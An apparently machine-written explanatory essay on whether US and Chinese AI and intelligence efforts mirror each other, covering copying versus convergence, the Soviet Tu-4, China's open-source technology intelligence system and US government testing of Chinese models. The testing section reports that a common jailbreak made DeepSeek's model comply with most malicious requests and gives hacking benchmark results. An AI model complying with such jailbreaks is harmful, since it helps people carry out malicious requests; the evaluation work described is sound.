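# Whether the US and China are mirroring each other's AI capabilities and intelligence efforts

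## What would count as mirroring

Mirroring means that one side's AI or intelligence activity has come to resemble the other's because that side has observed the other. The United States and China watch each other's AI work closely. Their companies sell similar chatbots and coding agents, both armed forces want software that helps commanders decide faster, and both countries' spy services have more material than their staff can read. These similarities are easy to see, but showing that they result from observation requires evidence about who knew what, and when.

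### The actors

In both countries, private companies build most frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the American frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also making models. The Chinese field is far more crowded and includes DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, technology giants such as Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Huawei, and the food-delivery company Meituan.

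Many Chinese firms release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and adapt. An American lab can therefore examine a Chinese open-weight model's parameters directly, while a Chinese lab mostly sees only a closed American model's replies to prompts.

China's armed forces (the People's Liberation Army, or PLA) and the US defence department (the Pentagon) buy and build AI for war. The Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence service, spies abroad and hunts foreign spies at home. The United States divides that work among several agencies. The CIA recruits human sources abroad and writes analysis for the president, the NSA intercepts foreign communications, and the FBI does most of the spy-catching. A smaller body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tests AI models, including Chinese ones, for the US government. Much of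 what these organisations know about the rival country is open-source intelligence (a term unrelated to open-source software), which is drawn from publicly available material such as research papers, patents and procurement notices.

American models were ahead in early December 2026, though the size of the lead depends heavily on how it is measured. Qi (祁) (2026), a Chinese AI entrepreneur's essay titled *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (on why American models have pulled ahead again), gives the latest scores on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis: 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 62 each for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon, and 47 for the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, in twelfth place. The same Kimi model scores 55 and ranks fourth in Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, which uses the index as it was before a late-October revision added harder engineering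 and science tasks. Other measures show a much smaller gap. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) cites a figure of 2.7% from Stanford University's annual AI Index, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3% in October. The gap looks larger when measured in time. The research group Epoch AI found, in data running to December 2025, that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American and that Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. CAISI (2026) placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April. Strong models get similar scores on an easy test, so a gap of 3% and a gap of eight months may well describe the same pair of models.

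### Four explanations of a resemblance

Copying means reproducing a rival's model, method, programme or practice, whether or not theft is involved. An American lab that adopts a training method from a Chinese paper is copying, and so is a Chinese lab that trains its model on an American model's outputs, a technique called distillation.

Countering also starts from watching the rival, but the aim is to defeat what the rival has, and the result may look nothing like it. When Soviet bombers could reach North America, the United States responded with chains of radar stations and squadrons of interceptors. Countering does sometimes produce a look-alike, because the best answer to a weapon can be another of the same kind, such as a drone built to hunt other drones.

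The two countries' AI efforts can be alike because both drew on a common source, without either having looked at the other. Nearly every large language model in both countries is based on the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017, so sharing that design is not evidence of copying. A common source can be hard to distinguish from copying, since public research also comes from a particular lab. A workable rule is to treat a method as a common source if the whole field was already using it when the adopter took it up, and as copying if it was the rival's own recent work.

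That leaves independent convergence, where both sides face the same problem and reach the same solution separately. An army with more sensor data than analysts will want software to sort it, whatever its rival does.

One country mirrors the other if it copies the other's capabilities or intelligence efforts, or if it counters them by building something similar. Similarities don't count as mirroring if the two countries arrived at the same solution independently or drew on a common source. The distinction matters for policy because secrecy and export controls can slow a country that is copying, but do much less against one that would have found the same solution anyway.

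### Mirror-imaging

Mirror-imaging is an error in an observer's thinking and is different from mirroring. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999), a book drawn from articles written for CIA analysts, describes it as filling gaps in one's knowledge of another country by assuming that its leaders will act as one's own would. In one example, from 1977, American intelligence had evidence of what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa. Many analysts dismissed it because they thought South Africa had no enemy against whom a nuclear weapon would be useful, but the country went on to build nuclear weapons.

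With AI, the error can lead an analyst to confuse any of the four explanations with another. Suppose an American analyst reads that the PLA is developing a system much like one the Pentagon already has. If she assumes that the Chinese system serves the same purpose, she may report a copy when its designers meant it as a counter, or were solving a problem that American forces do not have. Or she may assume that any sensible military would build such a system, and so mistake a real case of borrowing for convergence. Chinese analysts who study the Pentagon can make the same mistakes, and a government that acts on one may speed up its own AI development to compete with a rival that was not racing it.

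The cure, as far as there is one, is evidence that does not depend on guessing what the other side had in mind.

### Four tests, and their limits

Dates are the easiest evidence to gather. An earlier programme cannot be a copy of a later one, so the order of events can rule out copying but cannot prove it. A lag of seven months is about what one would expect if Chinese labs copied American models, but it might also occur if they worked alone with fewer advanced chips. Public dates are also less reliable than they look, because labs finish models some time before releasing them, and armies and spy services announce their programmes late or never.

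Documents can show that one side studied the other. The strongest evidence is an order to copy the rival or an engineering report on its system. A budget request that cites the rival is much weaker evidence, because officials know that a foreign threat helps them win funding. Even good documents usually show only that one side had access to the other's work and took an interest in it, not that it adopted anything. Both countries pay people to read what the other publishes, and most of that reading probably changes nothing. A lack of documents proves very little when the files are secret.

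The best evidence of copying is often a shared detail that serves no purpose, especially a shared error. Two long-range bombers will both have large wings because they need them to fly far, but if both also have the same useless bracket, one was probably copied from the other. Mapmakers have long drawn streets that don't exist so they can tell when someone has copied their map.

Copying is harder to identify in AI because models on both sides learn from the same web. A chatbot that gives a rival's name as its own may have been trained on the rival's answers, or may have picked them up from public pages. Missing abilities are even weaker evidence. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test, reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 failed to run code of its own choosing on the target in any of 41 hacking tasks,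 while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* treats the shortfall as support for an accusation by the US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's models. That may be right, but Kimi K3 would show the same shortfall if Moonshot had simply put less work into hacking skills.

The last test is where the two designs differ. A copier departs from the original wherever its own factories, laws or chips force it to, and wherever it already has a part that will do, so not every difference is evidence against copying. The location of the differences matters more than their number. Changes confined to parts that the later builder could not make, or did not need to imitate, do not weaken the case for copying. A different basic layout weakens it badly. If the later system is shaped around a weak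 point in the earlier one, countering becomes the better explanation. This test cannot establish where the shared parts came from.

### The Tu-4

The Soviet Tu-4 bomber shows what evidence of undoubted copying looks like. *Carbon Copy Bomber* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2009) describes how the Soviet Union obtained the American B-29, then the most advanced bomber in the world. On 29 July 1944, a B-29 damaged in a raid on Manchuria landed at Vladivostok. Two more landed in the following months and a fourth crashed nearby. The Soviet Union was not at war with Japan, so it interned the crews. It later let them slip out through Iran but kept the aircraft.

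Stalin wanted a strategic bomber, but the one Andrei Tupolev was developing was behind schedule and lacked essential bombing and navigation equipment. In June 1945 Stalin ordered Tupolev to copy the B-29 instead, down to the smallest detail, within two years. Tupolev's engineers took one B-29 apart into thousands of pieces. They measured, photographed, weighed and described each piece and worked out what it was made of. The Soviets kept a second B-29 for reference and flew a third to gather data and train test crews. The copy, the Tu-4, first flew on 19 May 1947, almost three years after the B-29 entered combat.

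In August three Tu-4s flew over an air show in Moscow. Western observers at first took them for the interned B-29s, a reasonable guess since three of those could fly. A fourth aircraft in the display ruled this out because it was a passenger version of the bomber, a type the Americans had never sent to Vladivostok.

So the dates fit, the builders had the original, and there was an explicit order to copy it. Few cases will be this well documented, and the record took a long time to assemble. CBS News' *Piece By Piece* reports that a 12-year investigation by the Smithsonian's air and space museum, with the Russian government's help, uncovered new details of how the engineers copied it.

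Soviet mills could not roll aluminium sheet to American dimensions, so engineers checked the strength each part needed and chose a slightly thicker or thinner metric sheet. They still kept the aircraft within one percent of its target weight. They also replaced the American machine guns with 23 mm cannon. These differences do not count against copying, because the Soviets made them where they could not reproduce the original or preferred their own weapon.

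Soviet engineers did not copy the Tu-4's engine from the captured aircraft, although it resembled the B-29's Wright engine in size and layout. Their industry had built earlier Wright engines under licence for years and developed the Tu-4's engine from that work. The Soviet and American engines shared some early faults, including fires in the induction system. These are better explained by the engines' common source and the difficulty of getting that much power out of that kind of engine, but an investigator who knew only about the fires might have called them a carried-over error and declared the engine a copy. The airframe and engine of the same aircraft therefore need different explanations, and there is no reason to expect an AI system to be simpler.

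An open-weight model is the closest thing in AI to an interned bomber, because a rival can examine every parameter at leisure. But it reveals less than a bomber does, since the parameters do not show what data the developers used or most of how they trained the model.

### Three answers

One common answer is that the United States leads and China copies. Kratsios's accusation against Moonshot is typical of the claim that China copies. The dates suggest that the United States does lead, at least for general models, but a lead is not evidence of copying. Qi accepts that distillation probably helped Chinese labs catch up, but notes that the companies concerned have not publicly confirmed all the details and that nobody can yet say how much of their progress it explains. He also credits DeepSeek with a good deal of original work.

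Qi's account is closer to a second answer, in which each side copies and counters the other. He says Chinese firms closed the gap through public papers, open technology, clever engineering and distillation, while American firms adopted Chinese methods for making models cheaper to run. OpenAI and Anthropic are now countering by trying to block unauthorised distillation. This answer fits the companies fairly well, but evidence about chatbots cannot show whether it fits the two militaries, whose AI programmes can look strikingly alike from outside.

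The third answer is that the two countries are following different paths and their resemblance is overstated. Gul writes that the two industries are "not mirror images". American labs mostly keep their models closed and aim at artificial general intelligence, whereas Chinese firms tend towards open weights and practical uses. The Chinese firms also come from many parts of the economy. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund and Z.ai out of Tsinghua University. Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips. Bloomberg Intelligence analysts, cited in ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), draw a similar contrast between American labs that rely on plentiful Nvidia chips and Chinese labs that economise.

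These differences are real, but they are between industries, so they aren't evidence about the PLA or the MSS. An industry with a different structure can also still borrow its rival's methods wholesale. Some of the differences are a response to American policy, because Chinese labs learned to do more with less computing power while Washington was restricting their access to the best chips.

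## How China studies American AI through open sources

China can learn a great deal about American AI without spying, because American researchers publish papers, file patents, give talks and post their work histories online. Hannas and Chang (2019), in *China's Access to Foreign AI Technology*, judged that the main practices that bring foreign AI knowledge to China are legal. Their survey for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University excluded espionage, so it does not show how much China gains from theft by comparison.

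### What Chinese institutions want to know

Chinese laboratories and ministries want to know where American research is heading, which methods work and who is behind them. They are also interested in chips, and a state information centre in Shenzhen serves the semiconductor industry, among others. They pay a lot of attention to researchers. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a national AI plan that called for recruiting top AI researchers worldwide and working with leading foreign institutes. It also encouraged Chinese companies to buy foreign firms and open research centres abroad. The PLA is interested in military uses of AI and has its own people reading open sources. *Private Eyes*, a study by the American security company Recorded Future, concludes that the PLA almost certainly sees open sources as increasingly valuable and is developing new technology to process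 them.

Hannas and Chang write that Chinese collectors first looked for components of weapons and products, then for the technology to manufacture them, and finally for the basic science behind them. AI belongs with the basic science. A competent team can often rebuild an algorithm from a good description, so the timing of collection matters as much as the subject, because a team that reads the description early gains time.

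### From a foreign paper to a Chinese laboratory

Science and technology intelligence is the systematic tracking of foreign research and technology, using public or secret sources. According to CSET, China's system is based on statutes dating from 1958 and supported the country's development of nuclear weapons. China therefore did not build it in response to American AI or to American agencies' current use of AI.

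The work begins with a State Council directive that names a class of technologies. Ministries turn it into policy, and outreach offices then advertise for specialists and organise conferences on the theme. Hannas and Chang could follow AI through this process. Science parks for returning scholars began asking for AI start-ups in 2017, and AI moved from eighth among the fields in a 2018 call to second in the 2019 one. But they usually could not trace the collection of a particular technology back to the office that wanted it.

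Collectors gather journals, patents and technical standards, and attend conferences. China also hosts many conferences itself. One Chinese portal listed 399 past and planned AI conferences with Chinese sponsors between mid-2017 and the end of 2019. Diplomats also help. Fedasiuk, Weinstein and Puglisi (2021) examined 642 reports that the science and technology sections of Chinese embassies and consulates filed from 2015 to 2020.

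Specialist institutes sort and analyse the material, including the civilian Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China and its military counterpart, the China Defense Science and Technology Information Center. The profession has more than a dozen journals and employs experts in all the relevant sciences. CSET also found that it emphasises measuring its results and keeping in contact with its "customers", who range from laboratories and firms to national leaders. Technology transfer centres in the major cities help companies turn foreign and Chinese research into products.

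If an American lab published a cheaper way to train a model, a collector would file the paper, an analyst would compare it with similar work and report on the trend, and a ministry would use the report to decide what to fund. Meanwhile, an engineer at a Chinese AI company would probably have already read the paper online.

CSET puts the workforce at about 100,000, including collectors, analysts and field staff. CSET's *Open source intelligence is indispensable for countering threats* adds that they pay particular attention to the United States. The figure covers every field of science and technology, so only some of these people can be working on AI. The estimate comes from William Hannas, co-author of the 2019 survey, and he and his colleagues work mainly from Chinese documents. These documents are good evidence of how the system is organised but weaker evidence of how well it works, because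 many of their authors work for it. Hannas and Chang describe much of the wider technology transfer network as disorganised and duplicative.

### The contrast with the United States

CSET argues that China turns to open sources first when gathering intelligence. American agencies rely more on secrets and use public material mainly to support classified reporting. They also give science and technology intelligence a lower priority, whereas China's top leaders take a personal interest in it and use it to make national decisions.

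CSET suggests that language may be part of the reason. The Chinese word *qingbao* covers both "information" and "intelligence", so it applies to a foreign journal as well as to a stolen document. This is a weak explanation for such a large difference. A simpler one is that the United States publishes far more about itself than China does, so a Chinese analyst can learn more from open sources than an American one can. Recorded Future makes this point about the two countries' armed forces, and expects the imbalance to last because neither country is likely to change how open it is.

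The systems also have different purposes. The Chinese system tracks foreign technology and transfers it to China, while American analysts need to track both those transfers and China's own research to understand Chinese science accurately. CSET still recommends that the United States create a national centre for science and technology analysis, and it cites the Chinese system as proof that such a centre can work and as a source of ideas for building one. If the United States followed that advice, it would be mirroring a Chinese intelligence effort.

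### Supermind

In February 2024 Newsweek reported that Shenzhen was building a platform, nicknamed Supermind, that would use AI to search the world's scientific literature for new technologies and the people behind them. The platform belongs to the city's International Science and Technology Information Center, which began work in 2023. The center advertised access to 300 million papers and 120 million patents, and a way to locate 130 million scholars. A person familiar with the project said that a user could ask for five leading experts in a field and then approach them all.

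The centre's own web page, translated by CSET as *International Science and Technology Information Center* (2024), supports much of this. Researchers anywhere in Shenzhen can read six large foreign databases for free, from the publishers Elsevier, Springer Nature and Wiley and the data company Clarivate. Software links papers, patents, experts and news in a knowledge graph, which maps the connections between people and subjects, and looks for trends in it. Another service profiles scientists around the world and helps government bodies, companies and universities find, assess and hire them.

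The centre exists and openly offers to spot talent, but it is unclear how well it does so. The size of the databases is the centre's own claim. The reported cost of $280 million, mostly city money, comes from the same anonymous person, and the centre declined Newsweek's request for an interview. Kevin Gamache, head of research security at Texas A&M University, predicted that China would use the platform to recruit selected scientists and place people in particular laboratories. That may happen, but neither Newsweek nor the translated page identifies any person China hired or technology it obtained through Supermind.

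Parts of the platform are also fairly ordinary, since university libraries everywhere pay for the same journals. Hannas told Newsweek that some private American companies already use AI in this way, and the CIA was developing an AI tool for open sources too. He thought it logical that competition would lead both countries to build such systems. But they would have reason to build them even without competing, because both face more papers than anyone can read. The Shenzhen centre was approved in 2021 and a CIA official spoke publicly about the agency's tool in 2023, but those dates don't show whether either country copied the other.

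### People who carry knowledge

Papers rarely include everything the researchers learned, such as which experiments failed or how they got an unreliable system to work. China has long paid to recruit people who have that kind of knowledge. The Chinese Academy of Sciences started a recruitment programme in 1994, and the best-known programme, the Thousand Talents Plan, followed in 2008. Some participants move to China. Others visit, or keep their foreign jobs and send information back, an arrangement the programmes call "two bases".

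Hannas and Chang searched for Thousand Talents recruits in AI and stopped at 100 examples. Most were from the United States, typically university professors, and some had also received money from the US government, including the Defense Department. The search does not show what the recruits passed on, and it is hard to repeat because the programme no longer publishes its lists.

Joint research is a wider channel. Microsoft has run a laboratory in Beijing since 1998 and Google opened an AI centre there in 2017, while Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent set up labs on the American west coast. According to a figure cited by Hannas and Chang, 53% of China's AI papers had international co-authors. They know of no measure of which country gains more from such arrangements, but some American gains are easy to find. In 2015 researchers at Microsoft's Beijing lab published the residual network, a way of training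 much deeper neural networks, and Google's researchers used the same idea in the transformer two years later.

The strongest case for mutual benefit is that many Chinese researchers stay in America. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, by Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), found that American strength in AI still depended on Chinese talent. Matt Sheehan followed 100 Chinese researchers who worked at American organisations in 2019 and had papers accepted that year at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. By 2025, 87 were still in the United States and ten had returned to China, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. The article also cites an estimate that 38% of top AI researchers at American organisations in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities. On these numbers, study abroad has brought more talent to the United States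 than knowledge back to China, though one returning researcher can teach many others.

The balance of AI talent is shifting toward China, mainly because more Chinese researchers never leave. For Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, Damien Ma and Binyi Yang traced the careers of more than 10,000 researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2025. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that 41% worked in China, up from 27% in 2022, and 34% in the United States, down from 46%. Over the same three years, the share with a first degree from China rose from 46% to 57%. The careers are self-reported, and counting conference authors misses people at companies that keep their best work secret, which probably lowers the American share. Neither problem is likely to explain a change this large.

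DeepSeek is a good example of the new pattern. In a June 2026 study for Stanford University's Hoover Institution, Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart examined the 356 researchers credited on the company's seven main papers. Of the 271 whose affiliations they could establish, 145 had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions, and another 80 had worked or studied in the United States. Those 80 were the most accomplished group, averaging 4,108 citations, and most of them now live in China. Citation counts can't show whether American training made them better researchers or the best Chinese researchers were the most likely to get places at American institutions.

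### Does the reading speed up Chinese AI?

All researchers read foreign work, so the reading matters here only if it changes what someone in China builds.

Hannas and Chang give three reasons to think China benefits from its access to foreign technology. China has caught up in many fields, its projects for gaining access keep multiplying, and in some years it spent nearly as much on acquiring foreign technology as on its own research. The last two show only that Chinese officials believe the system works. China may also have caught up because it was building up its own science at the same time. Hannas and Chang's figures show that 43 Chinese universities had dedicated AI colleges or institutes by April 2019, 28 of which were founded in 2018. They also reject the view that China merely copies, and describe a hybrid of foreign models and domestic work.

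They did find some named transfers. A Chinese exchange association that recruits foreign experts listed about 6,570 cases of knowledge brought in from abroad, including research on human-computer interaction from Iowa State University and an AI-based camera that researchers at the University of Alabama had worked on. These cases come closer to proof of adoption than anything known about Supermind. But the association has an incentive to overstate the number because its job is to import knowledge, and the camera is far less advanced than a frontier model.

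The best measurements concern scientists returning to China in fields other than AI. SCCEI's *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, from a Stanford research centre on China's economy, summarises a 2026 working paper on articles in elite chemistry, physics and life science journals. The number of scientists returning each year rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022, and more than half of all returnees came from the United States. To isolate their effect, the researchers looked at scientists in China who already had foreign co-authors and then wrote a first paper with a returnee. A citation-based score of the local scientists' work rose by about 8% that year and by about 15% after three years. Since these scientists already had foreign co-authors, the returnees seem to have contributed more than foreign contacts.

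That is decent evidence that people carry useful knowledge to China, but it is not evidence about AI or about the 100,000 people who collect and analyse documents. The gains also varied a good deal between fields, with weak or no effects in the life sciences. The document collectors may add least in AI, because so many of its papers are free online and any engineer can read them without help from an institute. Reading also won't reveal methods that American labs have decided not to publish. The state system is more likely to help officials decide what to fund, or help universities find people to hire, than to teach DeepSeek's engineers how to train a model.

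Supermind could provide a better test, since only people with a Shenzhen internet address can use it. If it speeds up research, AI researchers in Shenzhen should have pulled ahead of similar researchers in other Chinese cities after it opened. There is good evidence that China reads American AI research on a large scale, but until someone makes such a comparison, there is very little evidence that its intelligence system speeds up Chinese AI progress.

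### New limits on openness

Both governments have been limiting these channels. In April 2023 China restricted foreign access to CNKI, its leading database of scientific papers. By June 2025 the Hoover Institution's *China Refocuses Its Science and Technology Ecosystem* listed greater secrecy among the features of Chinese science policy, along with national self-reliance and a stronger effort to recruit talent. Beijing has also reportedly stopped senior AI engineers from travelling abroad for fear that Western companies would poach them, according to *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026).

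Border rules that took effect on 15 September 2026 go further by letting Chinese authorities stop a citizen from leaving if that person has broken technology trade rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security or tech export* (2026) links the rules to Beijing's worry about losing technology as it competes with the United States. In April, China blocked Meta's purchase of Manus, a Singapore-based AI start-up with Chinese roots. China's internet regulator says the rules are aimed at illegal activity and will not affect ordinary travellers.

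The United States has made it harder for companies to hire foreign researchers and tightened visa rules, especially for Chinese graduate students in science. The Trump administration has also proposed a fee of $103,265 for each new H-1B visa, the usual permit for skilled foreign workers. China is trying to attract foreign scientists with a new visa and generous grants, but has had little success so far. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that for every 30 Chinese AI researchers in the United States in 2025, only one researcher in China had moved the other way.

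These restrictions are poor evidence of mirroring, even though they look alike. China's travel curbs are a fairly direct response to foreign recruiters and keep people from leaving. The American visa fee would apply to skilled workers from every country and would keep people out.

Their effects may still add up. Li, an analyst at RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, expects elite researchers to keep crossing borders while students and mid-career engineers find it harder. "What stops moving is the tacit layer," Li says in *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), meaning the know-how that never reaches a published paper. Chinese labs would then have less to copy and would need to work out more for themselves. The United States would lose as well. The Quincy Institute, an American foreign-policy think tank, warns that if China becomes the centre of world science, Americans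 will see less of the most advanced research. It wants Washington to guard truly sensitive technologies and leave basic research open.

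## How the United States tracks Chinese AI

American analysts have less public material to read than their Chinese counterparts, and they look for different things in it. The US government wants to know how far Chinese models lag behind American ones, how much computing power China has, which projects the state directs, and which AI systems the PLA is using.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave most of the work of assessing Chinese AI models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models, track the adoption of foreign AI and look for security flaws and foreign influence in it. The plan also told the intelligence agencies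 to collect and share intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects. Their work is harder because chip stockpiles and weapons can't be downloaded and tested the way openly released models can.

### Testing released models

Evaluators give a Chinese model and several American ones the same tasks and count how many each model solves. If the Chinese developer has published the weights, CAISI can run the model on its own servers without the developer's cooperation.

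CAISI published its first results in September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost all of them. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. CAISI also found DeepSeek's models much easier to misuse. When testers used a common jailbreak (a way to get around a model's safeguards), DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

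CAISI next reported on Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, in December 2025. It called the model the most capable from China at the time of its release, but still behind the leading American models. Kimi solved 56% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, compared with 63% for GPT-5 and 67% for Opus 4. On a set of hacking challenges, it scored 40% to GPT-5's 74%. It did beat GPT-5 in one mathematics contest, by 93% to 92%.

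In May 2026, CAISI estimated in months how far DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged, which neither set of published findings had done. It used a method borrowed from school examinations, which gives every model an ability, θ, and every task a difficulty, δ. The model's chance of solving the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability, and a better chance on easier tasks. CAISI estimated these values from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to five subject areas, and plotted each model's ability against its release date. V4 Pro's estimated ability was roughly level with that of GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

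| Test | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Science problems (FrontierScience) | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
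| Mathematics contest (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Overall ability score | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

On this scale, each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of success. If V4 has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

The eight-month lag is an average of very uneven gaps. V4 nearly matches the best American model in mathematics and science but trails badly in hacking, abstract puzzles and rewriting programs. Officials concerned mainly about cyberattacks should probably assume a longer lag, although CAISI estimated V4's hacking score from only a sample of the tasks.

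In DeepSeek's own tests, V4 matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. CAISI's figure is more believable because CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results. Two of the tests on which V4 did worst also use questions that CAISI or the tests' creators keep private, so a developer could not easily have trained a model on them.

In July 2026 CAISI and its British counterpart tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 only for hacking, and ran a limited set of tests because of how the model was hosted. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. The leading American models averaged 76% (Shen 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to complete, K3 got to step 17 of 32 on average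 and the best American models to step 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest models finished it in six and seven. The simulated network had no defenders, so none of these scores measures how a model would do against a well-guarded company.

UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. Ordinary customers can't switch them off, whereas K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The gap between what a hacker could get out of the American and Chinese models was therefore probably smaller than the gap in their scores.

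CAISI has become much quicker at publishing reports on Chinese models. Its report on DeepSeek's R1 came out eight months after the model, its report on Kimi K2 Thinking after five weeks, and its report on K3 after seven days, before the date Moonshot had set for releasing the weights.

Testing reveals nothing about unreleased models and very little about the chips and data used to build released ones. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) also warns that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect.

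### Can a government grade its rivals?

The Commerce Department, which runs these tests, also promotes American AI. When the first results came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". CAISI also works with American AI companies, and has had testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. Chinese readers might reasonably question whether it would publish a result that embarrassed these companies.

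The choice of tests can be slanted even if the scoring is honest. CAISI measures how often models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, and found that Kimi K2 Thinking did so about 26% of the time in Chinese and 7% in English. This is useful, but CAISI's published evaluations have no matching score for the American government's talking points. Outsiders also can't check results from private tests, because the questions are kept secret to keep them out of training data.

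Independent estimates suggest that these problems have not distorted the measured lag much. Epoch AI's average of seven months is close to CAISI's eight. *Red Lines* (2026), by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, puts the lag at three to 12 months. In November, Ahmed (2026) put it at up to nine months in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. These estimates may share some errors, because most evaluators use some of the same public tests.

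Other comparisons favour China more. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* cites Bloomberg Intelligence figures that put the performance gap at 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Moonshot's model overtook OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's index in October. A month later, OpenAI's next flagship was well ahead of Moonshot's model. Both sides release models so often that a single estimate of the lag quickly goes out of date.

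CAISI has also published findings favorable to DeepSeek. In 2025 it reported that one American model cost 35% less to use than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, but in 2026 it found DeepSeek's V4 cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven tests.

Chinese critics object less to the scores than to their purpose. The journal Wenhua Zongheng, which published a translation of *Red Lines*, told readers to approach it critically and described it as a product of confrontational thinking. The journal argued that American hawks use such "security threats" to lobby for holding China back. CNAS does want the results to lead to action, and recommends that the Commerce Department publish a security assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release and that Washington coordinate a response with its allies. Researchers with a policy in mind can still produce an accurate assessment,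 but the policy may well influence which risks they look for.

American politics has damaged CAISI's work more visibly. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days in April 2026. In May the Commerce Department deleted a web page about the testing agreements. In June officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out a new executive order on AI, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

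The pause drew complaints from both parties. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to the White House about it, and Senator Budd's office (2026) published his argument that CAISI's research helps American developers and should be released where possible. The Kimi K3 assessment did come out in July, but in August Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained that CAISI still had no permanent director and was refusing to publish findings on how Chinese models manipulate content. If he is right, officials were withholding results that would have made China look bad. Although that bias would be unexpected, the public would still see only the results officials chose to release.

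CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, according to NIST. The name changed after President Trump ordered agencies in September to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). Most of the work described here appeared under the old name.

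### Counting chips and data centres

Computing power limits how large a model a lab can train and how many people can use it, so estimating China's chip supply helps predict its models. Analysts add up the chips that Nvidia and others sold to China legally, those that Chinese factories made and those that smugglers brought in. Company accounts give a fair idea of the legal sales.

The second is less certain. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. An estimate like that depends on how many chips leave the factory in working order, a figure Huawei does not publish. Smuggling is even harder to measure. CNAS researchers estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as their middle figure.

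Data centres are easier to find because they are large, use a lot of electricity and need builders. In June 2025 the intelligence company Strider and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, published a list of 207 Chinese AI data centres with their addresses, owners, computing capacity and operating status. The Washington Times (2025) describes one of them, an underwater centre off Hainan that runs assistants based on DeepSeek's models and can handle about 7,000 conversations a second. Strider reports that the main companies behind it have ties to the Chinese military and government.

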